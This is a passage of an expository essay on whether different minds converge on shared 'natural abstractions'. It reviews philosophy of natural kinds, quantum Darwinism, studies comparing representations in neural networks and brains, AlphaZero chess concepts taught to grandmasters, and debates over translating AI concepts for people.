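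Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, uses the example of Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a gas doubles when its volume halves at a fixed temperature. The law has nothing to describe in a vast container that holds only a few particles, because they don't form anything like a gas, although they still exist and obey their own laws. An iron bar is continuous in one successful theory and a lattice of atoms in another.

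On this view, scale is a property of the thing described, not of the observer. Whether a flask contains enough molecules to behave as a gas, for example, does not depend on the observer's size. The view therefore supports the claim that natural abstractions exist, but leaves open which of them an observer will use. Ladyman also thinks that scientists accept something as real only when independent kinds of evidence agree on it. Temperature turns up in many different contexts, whereas a glider appears only on its board. Wallace (2024) thinks real patterns only partly explain how descriptions at different scales fit together, and finds the rest of the explanation in their mathematical structure.

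Another philosopher, John Dupré, defends pluralism, the position that many different classifications are equally good. Franklin-Hall illustrates this with biology in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent, and each classification suits what its users want to explain. Chemists' classifications might also have been different if their interests had been. They define an element by its atomic number, regardless of atomic weight. If early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, they might have used weight as well, because heavier atoms of the same element can react noticeably more slowly.

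If pluralism is true, natural abstractions can still exist, and one observer can still learn another's. But default use is unlikely wherever there are more good classifications than an observer can keep track of. Pluralism also differs from the view that any starting set of categories would do, because a pluralist can still reject a category such as animals born on a Tuesday.

### Which observers to average over

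Franklin-Hall proposes a position between saying that the world alone determines the natural kinds and saying that our purposes do. On the first view, the true kinds have nothing to do with scientists' interests. But those interests influence scientists' categories, so it would be remarkable luck if our categories matched the true kinds. The second view has absurd results, such as that three particular ceiling fans and a geranium would form a natural kind if people's only aim were to pick out those four objects.

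On Franklin-Hall's account, a category is a natural kind if it serves us well and would also serve most "neighbouring agents", inquirers whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. Different purposes then lead to the same category, as liquid from all parts of a bottle passes through its neck. Two facts about the world make such bottlenecks possible:

- Features come in clusters. Inquirers interested in different features of an animal will often arrive at the same species, because those features occur together.
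- Some parts have many uses. Neurons contribute to so many abilities in so many animals that people investigating quite different behaviour will need the concept.

Neither holds everywhere. Some features of the immune system vary widely within a species, and tooth wear can depend more on where an animal lives than on its species. Someone who cared only about these features would sort animals differently. Constellations also fail the test, but in their case this is because navigators could have divided the stars in many other ways that worked just as well.

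After the conversation with Wentworth, Soto similarly suggested that one could remove the dependence on the observer by calling an abstraction natural if it is, on average, a good summary for most observers and goals. Soto added that this would be of little use if observers needed very different summaries, so the important question is how much they actually converge.

Whether the world favours some descriptions over others depends on which observers are included in the average. If the average covers every conceivable set of aims, it may favour no description, just as the full range of scoring rules for the pixel board gives no reason to group one pair of pixels rather than another. The average does favour some descriptions when the world destroys part of the information. In the particle example, only the well is still useful ten steps later.

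Franklin-Hall avoids the first problem by including only agents close to us, and accepts that people decide what counts as close. This is reasonable for an account of human science, whose categories should still be useful when scientists' interests change. It helps less with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is also meant to cover minds that are not close to us. Franklin-Hall also assumes an objective list of features, one that includes green but not grue, so the account does not answer Soto's question about where the starting set comes from.

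A third choice would be to average over the observers that could physically exist, with working sensors and parts that stay together. The laws of physics would then determine which observers count, and would exclude minds scattered across the solar system. But the average depends on how common each kind of physically possible observer is, which nobody knows.

### Copies in the environment

One result from physics applies to nearly all physically possible observers. Quantum theory allows an object to be in a combination of two positions, yet everyone who looks at a tree finds it in the same place. Wojciech Zurek and his collaborators explain this agreement by a process they call quantum Darwinism. Observers usually learn about an object indirectly, by intercepting a small part of the light or air that has interacted with it, and this environment contains many copies of the same information.

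In a simplified case, an object can be on the left (L) or the right (R), and 1000 photons bounce off it. Each photon ends up in a state l or r that records the side. If the object started in an equal combination of the two positions, the object and the photons together are then in the state

(|L⟩|l l … l⟩ + |R⟩|r r … r⟩) / √2.

The information that a group of photons gives about the object depends on the size of the group as follows:

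| Photons an observer has | Information about the object (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 999 | 1 |
| 1000 | 2 |

The first bit is which side the object is on. A thousand observers can each catch one photon, learn the side and agree, without disturbing the object or one another's evidence. The second bit concerns how the two possibilities are combined, and an observer who misses even one photon cannot learn it. Interactions can copy only perfectly distinguishable alternatives, such as left and right here, so how the object interacts with its surroundings determines which facts about it many observers can learn.

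This is a physical version of the redundancy condition for natural latents. It also supports default use to some extent, because observers who rely on scattered light will find the side easy to learn and the second bit practically impossible to learn, whatever their goals.

The result depends on dividing the world into an object, an environment and separate fragments of that environment. One could describe the same photons by keeping the first record and replacing each of the others with whether it matches the one before. The first fragment would then reveal the side, while the other 999 would always read "match" and reveal nothing. This description has no copies, although the physical state is the same. Locality is again the main reason to prefer the usual division.

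The usual division is a reasonable assumption for observers with eyes or cameras, since photons travel separately and two eyes in different places catch different ones. But these observers agree only on facts that the light records, such as where a tree is standing. They still have to choose whether to classify the tree with the oaks or with the street trees, and quantum Darwinism doesn't determine that choice.

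## Evidence from trained networks and brains

Scattered light lets many observers agree on where a tree stands, but it doesn't determine how they classify it. Researchers can study classification directly in artificial neural networks, because they can record every number inside a network and train two networks that differ in only one respect. Since 2024, many have compared networks with each other and with brains. These comparisons bear most directly on default use.

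### How researchers measure alignment

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, often about a thousand, called its representation of that input. As Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, one list means nothing by itself. Training a network twice on the same data from different random starting settings produces two unrelated lists for "cat". But the relationships between lists can stay the same, for example that "cat" is close to "kitten" and far from "truck". Researchers therefore measure representational alignment by showing two networks the same inputs and comparing the distances between lists within each network.

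Suppose that two networks each describe five pictures with a single number:

| | Oak | Maple | Pine | Bus | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

One common measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each picture, the researcher finds the k closest pictures in each network, counts how many are on both lists and divides by k. The overlap is the average of these scores. With k = 1, the lists match for the bus and the lorry, which are each other's nearest neighbours, but not for any of the trees, so the overlap is 0.4. With k = 2 it rises to 0.8, because in both networks the two pictures closest to each tree are the other two trees. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of pictures. That is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2.

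Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all the distances. The researcher ranks the ten pairs of pictures from closest to farthest in each network and calculates the correlation between the two rankings, which is 0.79 here.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from two tables of similarities, K_A and K_B, with their averages subtracted:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

The top line multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the products, and the bottom line scales the result so that identical tables score 1. CKA is 0.93 in the example because the large difference between trees and vehicles contributes most of the score. The same two networks can therefore score anything from 0.4 to 0.93, depending on the measure.

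Comparisons with brains usually need another step, because a network's numbers don't correspond one to one with brain measurements. Researchers look for weights that predict each brain measurement from the network's numbers, then test the predictions on new pictures. Fitting these weights can hide differences. Suppose shape counts a hundred times as much as colour in one network, and the reverse is true in another. The first represents a red bus as similar to a blue bus, while the second represents it as similar to a strawberry. Suitable weights can rescale the features so that each network predicts the other perfectly, despite this difference.

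Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, and add that averaging over many pictures or brain regions can also hide differences. A perfect fit still shows that the two networks contain the same information, which bears on whether one could learn the other's categories. It doesn't show that they group things in the same way.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

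In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, training task or type of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that models either well enough should recover what cast them.

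The hypothesis is close to Wentworth's but stronger in one respect. The ideal networks that Huh and colleagues describe would agree on every distance between inputs, while Wentworth's hypothesis only requires different minds to share summaries such as "car".

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. They gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, then calculated the overlap with k = 10 for the pair of layers that matched best. More capable language models had a higher overlap with vision networks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* and reported an overlap of 0.135 for one typical pair. On average, about 1.35 of each picture's ten neighbours were the same in both networks, compared with 0.1 of the ten by chance. This is impressive for a language model and a network that had learned only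 from images, but it is far from full agreement.

### Better controls and larger collections

Larger networks can also get higher similarity scores by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When each representation contains many numbers and there are few inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Deeper networks also give researchers more pairs of layers to search. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

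To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded as a threshold:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, and calculated how closely each measure followed the language model's capability:

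| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, holds that as networks improve, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are.

Koepke and colleagues questioned how local this agreement is. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a 1,024-picture collection, and a picture's nearest neighbour may be quite unlike it because the collection has nothing closer. The team kept the same 1,024 pictures as starting points but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger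 collections.

For example, given a photograph of a car, a vision network searching a large collection may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Both are good matches. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the overlap hardly changed as the collection grew. One per cent of 15 million is 150,000 items, so the networks agree about broad categories but not about close matches.

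Even with longer captions, vision and language networks agreed less than two vision networks did. The researchers used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language networks was then 83–92% of that between two vision networks by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. Within single categories the RSA figure was 77–85%, so the disagreement is not confined to fine detail.

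They also used 55 language models to check whether the original trend had continued. It partly continued when they ranked the models by tests of text prediction and common sense, but alignment levelled off among the newer models when they used tests of knowledge, mathematics and logic.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both teams in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argued that the fall in overlap comes at least partly from a change of scale. In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the same measure tests agreement at a finer level. By their account, overlap can rise, stay level or fall as the collection grows, depending on the pair of networks. They measured the change as a collection grew from 256 photographs to 16,384. Their median rates imply these totals:

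| Pair of networks | Fall in overlap |
|---|---|
| The same language model with different random starts | 4% |
| Two vision networks | 58% |
| A vision network and a language model | 91% |
| Two unrelated networks | 98% |

The more two networks have in common, the finer the level at which they agree.

Shi and colleagues challenged Gröger's team by showing that the calibration itself can remove the trend in CKA. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. But leaving out a step that trims extreme values reversed the trend in one family, for both CKA and overlap. Because the measures are this sensitive and some families have only three model sizes, it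 is still unclear whether networks converge on all distances.

Agreement about broad categories has survived all these tests. Wentworth's hypothesis depends more on this than on agreement about every distance. However, two networks would also agree about broad categories if both had learned them from people.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee's *Umwelt* includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers, which people can't see, but excludes red. In April 2026 Bosch and colleagues proposed that two systems have similar representations to the extent that their senses, bodies, goals, resources and experience overlap. They deny that any one representation is best for every system. A more detailed representation is not always better. For example, people would need a brain about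 ten times as large to see the whole visual field as sharply as its centre.

Critics of the Platonic view argue that many differences between representations are systematic and useful. They interpret the view as claiming that good representations are alike and that the remaining differences are errors with no particular pattern. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, Bogong moths have neurons that help them steer by the stars, and migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. The evolutionary distance between species also predicts how differently their brains are connected. Differences between people and networks can be systematic too. Many image networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape.

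This is strong evidence that animals do not all use the same abstractions, but weaker evidence against Wentworth, who expects specialised agents to use only some of the natural abstractions. Bosch and colleagues also do not rule out shared representations. For example, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. In terms of natural latents, information about the obstacle is redundant across the senses.

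There is also evidence of agreement between species. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which people and macaque monkeys saw the same 92 pictures. About a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, the pattern of similarities between human brain signals for different pictures resembled the pattern in the monkeys' visual cortex. Both hypotheses predict this, since monkeys are capable observers and have eyes much like ours.

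One difference that Bosch and colleagues cite fits their hypothesis poorly. Networks with the same design and data can differ because they started from different random numbers, which have nothing to do with senses or goals. Shi and colleagues studied this in a very simple network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Even with unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances or on neighbours, but a standard penalty on large weights made the runs agree. Some differences between networks are therefore accidents of training, as one would expect on the Platonic view.

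### Data made by people

Stakenborg has a simpler explanation for the agreement between networks, which is that they are converging on the human view of the world. Vision networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from text that people chose to write. Much of both comes from the internet, and both are mostly about things of human size that matter to people. On this account, both kinds of network form a category for cars because people photograph cars and write about them.

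Bosch and colleagues agree, and add that people also choose the training tasks and give most networks similar designs. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure, but reject the Platonic conclusion, partly because all the data come from human life on Earth.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that alignment shows that two networks organise their inputs similarly, but not what their internal states stand for. If nearly every photograph of a cow also contained grass, two networks could represent the cow photographs in the same way while both were responding to the grass. To find out what the states stand for, a researcher would have to examine how each network uses the information.

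The Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses make different predictions:

| Situation | Platonic prediction | Umwelt prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Networks improve, but their data and goals remain different | Agreement keeps rising | Agreement stops at a level set by the overlap |
| Differences remain between good networks | They are unsystematic and shrink | They follow differences in senses, goals and data |
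| Networks learn from data far from human experience | They approach the same representation as other networks | They agree only as far as their data and tasks are alike |

Stakenborg's explanation differs from the Umwelt hypothesis mainly in emphasis. If shared data explain most of the agreement, changing only a network's goal should affect the agreement less than changing its data.

The levelling-off that Koepke's team found favours the Umwelt prediction, but not decisively. The Platonic hypothesis is about where networks end up as they improve, but the team kept the vision networks fixed while the language models improved. Much of the other evidence comes from language models released in 2022 and 2023, which are far less capable than today's best.

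### Changing only the data or only the objective

A cleaner test is to change one factor and hold the others fixed. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) did this with data in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three copies of one vision network from scratch, each on 10 million images:

- ordinary photographs, from sources such as Instagram and street views
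- satellite images, in which each pixel covers about 60 centimetres of ground
- microscope images of cells, with fluorescent dyes marking their parts.

The networks had the same design and were trained by the same method, without labels. The researchers then used each network to predict the brain activity of people looking at photographs of everyday objects and scenes.

All three networks improved at this during training, including the one trained only on images of cells. Raugel and colleagues suggest that very different kinds of images share simple statistics, and that these are enough to produce representations like those in the early visual areas of the brain. Edges are a plausible example, since a cell, a face and a coastline all have them. But the network trained on ordinary photographs did best in most brain regions, including the primary visual cortex.

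The result partly supports each hypothesis. Some features seem to be useful at every scale, as Wentworth would expect, but training a network on experience like ours makes it more similar to us. The test favoured the network trained on ordinary photographs, because the people in the scanner were looking at such photographs. The measure was also flexible, so it may have missed differences in how the networks organised what they had learned.

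Raugel and colleagues also varied the network's size. Increasing it from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation with brain activity only from 0.096 to 0.107. These averages are low partly because they include brain regions that have little to do with vision.

For the training objective, the clearest result is mathematical. Shi and colleagues analysed two standard objectives that both teach a network which items tend to occur together. In their idealised model, if one network puts two items at a squared distance D, the other puts them at

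g(D) = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting of the training. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so every item keeps its nearest neighbours, but the proportions change. This is the pattern that Gröger's team reported: agreement about neighbours without agreement about distances.

The two networks need a lot of data to reach this agreement. In simulations with 270 million examples, none of 96 pairs of networks agreed on the complete order of distances among eight test items. With 17 billion examples, 94 did.

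Real networks follow the theory only in part. In a comparison of 136 pairs of vision and language networks, allowing for this kind of stretching explained only about a tenth of one per cent more of the disagreement than simple rescaling did. The networks therefore disagree about which things are close together, as well as about how to scale the distances. Their two objectives are also very similar, since both depend on which things go together, whereas the players of the pixel game had scoring rules with nothing in common.

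### Molecules, proteins and galaxies

Networks that learn about atoms offer a test far from human scale. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules as input in the form of strings of letters, some take the 3D positions of atoms, and some work with proteins. The comparison also included general language models.

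Models with different kinds of input agreed considerably. On small molecules, the best agreement between models that read strings and models that use positions was higher than any Huh and colleagues found between vision and language. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as high again. This makes physical sense because the molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so a string listing the atoms and bonds nearly determines where the atoms are. A protein's sequence also largely determines how it folds. The two kinds of data are therefore redundant, in that the same facts can be worked out from either.

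Among models of materials, too, those that predicted energy better were more similar to the best model. Shared training data could explain part of this trend. The best model was trained on the same data collection used for the test, so other models trained on that collection would tend both to do well on the test and to resemble the best model. But the trend also appeared within families of models.

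Other results show that training data matter. On familiar kinds of material, two models with different designs but the same training data had more similar representations than two with the same design but different data. One model trained on a separate collection of small molecules predicted their energies very well, yet its representations were unlike those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and it did perform worse than a rival on a broader test.

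Nearly all the models did badly on large molecules unlike anything in their training data, but their representations were very similar and left out much of the important information. High alignment between models can therefore be a sign that they have all failed to learn important information.

These models are evidence against the idea that networks agree only because they learn from photographs and text about everyday things. But people still chose which structures to include in the training data, and 30 of the 34 trained models that take atomic positions as input learned from at least one of the same three collections of materials. Most of these models also learned energies that physicists had calculated with an approximate form of quantum mechanics, so they may agree partly because they learned the same approximation.

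Astronomy could provide a more independent test. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) points out that different surveys record the same objects in different ways, and that known physics offers an outside standard for judging what networks have learned. Telescopes are human instruments too, but many detect light that people cannot see, and human interests did not shape the galaxies they observe.

### What alignment can and cannot settle

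This evidence bears mainly on default use, which it supports for broad categories among networks with similar data and tasks. The agreement becomes coarser as the networks have less in common. Wentworth and his critics disagree most about highly capable systems that gather their own data with different sensors and for different goals, and no experiment has yet compared such systems.

These results are only indirect evidence about whether natural abstractions exist. An alignment score measures how similar two networks are, not how accurately they represent the world, so networks that had all learned the same mistake would also score highly. The results on molecules come closest to a direct test, because in that case physics explains why two kinds of data should reveal the same facts.

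A good fit between two networks shows that one contains the information the other uses. It is weaker evidence that one could learn the other's categories, because in these experiments a researcher with access to both networks did the fitting. An observer that meets an unfamiliar category usually has only examples, explanations and its own experience to learn from.

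## Whether one observer can learn another's abstractions

If different observers use different categories by default, Wentworth can still make the weaker claim that they could learn each other's. In his conversation with Soto, he accepted that a capable AI system might track many things that people don't, but he said there are hardly any natural abstractions that people couldn't learn when they needed them. Even if an AI system's goal concerned some odd arrangement of molecules, he thought he could probably understand the concept once he paid attention to it.

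Honeybees are a good test of this claim. A bee that has found flowers dances on the comb back at the hive. The angle of the dance from the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, and a longer run means the flowers are farther away. Anyone can learn this in a minute from a description, but *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that people needed years of study to work it out, and did so only because some of them wanted to understand bees. On this view, it is misleading to say that two observers converge on an abstraction if one of them has to study the other on purpose.

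Karl von Frisch, the biologist who decoded the bees' dances, found only in the 1940s that the circle and waggle dances differ mainly in the distance they signal. In the 1920s he had thought that bees danced in circles to announce nectar and waggled to announce pollen. One reader of the essay pointed out that bees of a common European type dance in circles for food within about 10 metres and waggle for food more than 40 metres away. Bees and people share the abstraction of distance, even though these cut-offs are specific to the bees.

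The objection is right about default use, since only people who study bees need these categories. But the case does show that a human can learn a bee's categories, although these were easy to learn because von Frisch already had the ideas of distance, direction, food and the sun. He was decoding a signal more than acquiring a new abstraction. The example also shows that learning can take far less time than discovery, since the dance took decades to work out because no bee could explain it, and someone who understands it can now teach it in a minute.

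### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its internal states nevertheless corresponded closely to many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

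They chose the concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, so it would expect to take about 61% of the points in a match.
2. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that it had considered. They looked for a list of numbers v, most of them zero, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every move, where z⁺ is the network's internal state in the chosen line and z⁻ its state in a weaker one. Each such v is a candidate concept.
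3. They tested whether a candidate was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves, studied examples of the concept and then faced new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether it was new, by checking that internal states from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce v better than states from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

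About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Many of the rest were already familiar or applied to only a single position, so failing a filter doesn't mean a candidate was beyond human understanding.

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move:

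| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king weak enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Chess players know each of these ideas, but the combination was unfamiliar. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

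Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to go either way, eight or more would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this. The researchers made this comparison only for the student network, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

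The result makes it likely that some people can learn some of a machine's concepts from a few examples. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already filtered out those that another network failed to learn. Chess also makes learning easier because people and AlphaZero have the same full view of the board, the same rules and the same goal, so people lack only the concept, not the data behind it.

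Other chess networks may be harder to read. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied one that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or they may just drop information that is no longer useful once the move is nearly determined. In either case, people might still be able to learn what the deeper layers contain.

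### Hard to discover, easy to learn

A larger experiment had the comparison group that the chess study lacked. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks in which every link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people rarely think of this because they avoid immediate losses.

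The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, every player studied the moves of a player from the previous generation. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, which had practised on 1,000 networks in the time people needed for six. The networks were always new, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

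Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 mixed groups, which began with machines, and it lasted until the final generation in 9 of them, long after the machines had gone. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed groups could describe the strategy in words.

This supports Wentworth on one point, since a strategy that almost nobody finds can still be easy to learn. But Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that people could learn the strategy, which can be stated in one sentence. They contrast it with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes better than any person can. Biologists routinely use its predictions, but the researchers see no sign that it has given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold.

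A more extreme case comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and two organisations that maintain the checking software confirmed it within a day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read all of it, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

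Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version of the AI proof is 60,000 pages long. Reading it at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people understanding, and that this one does not.

The proof may still use only concepts that people can grasp. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares it to how the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, by searching much further ahead than a person could. If he is right, people can follow each step but lack a summary of the whole. Claude may not have such a summary either, in which case there is no hidden abstraction to learn. Mathematicians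 have also had only two weeks with the proof, and the first proof of a theorem is often much longer than later ones.

### Representations without a human counterpart

A stronger claim is that AI systems use distinctions for which people have no concept. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call these xeno-representations. They imagine a state inside a language model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, for a musical phrase that seems about to end but doesn't, and for an exception that changes the meaning of a law. A person might call all of these "overturned expectations", but the state might represent something more specific.

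They support the possibility with a counting argument. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and one could number all these strings in a list. But if a network has infinitely many possible internal states, no list can include every way of sorting them into two groups, so some groupings have no description. A real network has only a finite number of states, N, but there are still 2^N ways to sort them, far more than anyone could describe briefly.

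The argument proves very little about what networks use. A thermometer with 256 possible readings has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible groups of readings, but nobody thinks it contains that many concepts. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most groupings are arbitrary, and leave open whether any trained network uses one that people can't describe.

Their point about how researchers search for concepts is more convincing. To find a concept inside a network, researchers usually start from a human one, such as truth or refusal, collect examples of it and look for a matching internal state. This method can hardly find concepts that humans don't already have. Finding many familiar concepts in language models is therefore weak evidence that these models contain few unfamiliar ones.

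Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first look for an internal state that recurs reliably in a model, then change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes in a consistent way, and only then ask what the state means. If the state and its effects were stable but every attempt to describe its meaning failed, it would be a candidate xeno-representation. Similarly, biologists have found rhythm and structure in sperm whales' calls but still don't know what most of the calls are for.

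People may be able to learn a concept they lack. AlphaZero's chess ideas would arguably have counted as xeno-representations until the grandmasters studied them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people should invent words for such concepts, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, but English speakers who live in the Netherlands learn what it means.

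An unfamiliar internal state might also not be an abstraction worth learning. In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth allowed that a system can use a summary that is easy to compute but wrong because it doesn't fit the world, so a strange state that made a model's predictions worse wouldn't count against his view. A compact, accurate and useful state that capable people still couldn't learn after plenty of examples and explanation would count against his fallback claim, but nobody has yet shown one.

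### Concepts that refer to the AI system itself

Yudkowsky wrote in a reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less agreement between human and AI concepts of what can be done with things, and much less wherever a concept depends on facts about the system's own workings.

One of Yudkowsky's examples of a concept an AI might lack is "easy to understand". Whether a person finds something easy depends on their memory, training and capacity for effort. An AI system has no feeling of effort, so it might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky added that an AI might turn out to have a counterpart to this concept. He is more worried about human values, which he thinks depend heavily on what people are like inside.

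Wentworth agreed that an AI system would not use "easy to understand" as people do. But he suggested that any system that has to predict people may need the human version of the concept, much as a doctor needs the concept of a pain that only the patient feels. The system could then have the information without being motivated by it. Another participant said similarly that a person could learn what extraterrestrials find easy, and what they value, by studying them like any other species.

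Yudkowsky's prediction is plausible for the concepts an observer uses by default, because a concept that depends on one observer's internals is of little use to an observer with different internals. Different internals are less of an obstacle to learning such a concept. Programmers understand what it means for a computer to run out of memory, although nothing quite like it happens to them. Engineers can also record everything that goes on inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a bee. If a system did sort problems by seven kinds of method, an engineer could measure how each method performed and reconstruct the categories.

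Translation could be harder if the AI system used no summaries at all. In the same discussion, Wentworth imagined a system that models the whole world with quantum fields. Its model would contain people and their concepts in the sense that it would contain every particle in their brains, but it would not reason with those concepts. Anyone giving it an instruction in its own terms would have to spell it out particle by particle. Wentworth does not expect anyone to build such a system.

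One reader replied that even this system could do the translating, by working out what people would say if asked whether something was, for example, part of a company. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, answered that predicting what people will say is different from using their concept. The two give different results when people are mistaken. Most of the sighted people in Kim and colleagues' study said that sharks have skin and not scales, so a system that predicted their answers would output "skin" even if it knew enough about sharks to get "scales" by using the concept of a scale. To check a translation, people therefore need cases in which they can find out the right answer independently.

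### Three situations for a translator

How hard it is to translate an AI system's concept depends mainly on what people already have:

| Situation | Example | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| People already have the concept | Human chess concepts in AlphaZero | A way to find it inside the system |
| People lack the concept but have the data to build it | AlphaZero's new chess concepts | Examples, time and perhaps a new word |
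| The concept depends on data or computation that people lack | Smells recorded by an electronic nose | Instruments, computers or a simpler substitute |

When people already have the concept, translation means searching the other observer's internal states for one that matches it. The main risk is a false match, such as mistaking a state that responds to grass for the concept of a cow. Pictures of cows on a beach would reveal the mistake, because the state would not respond to them.

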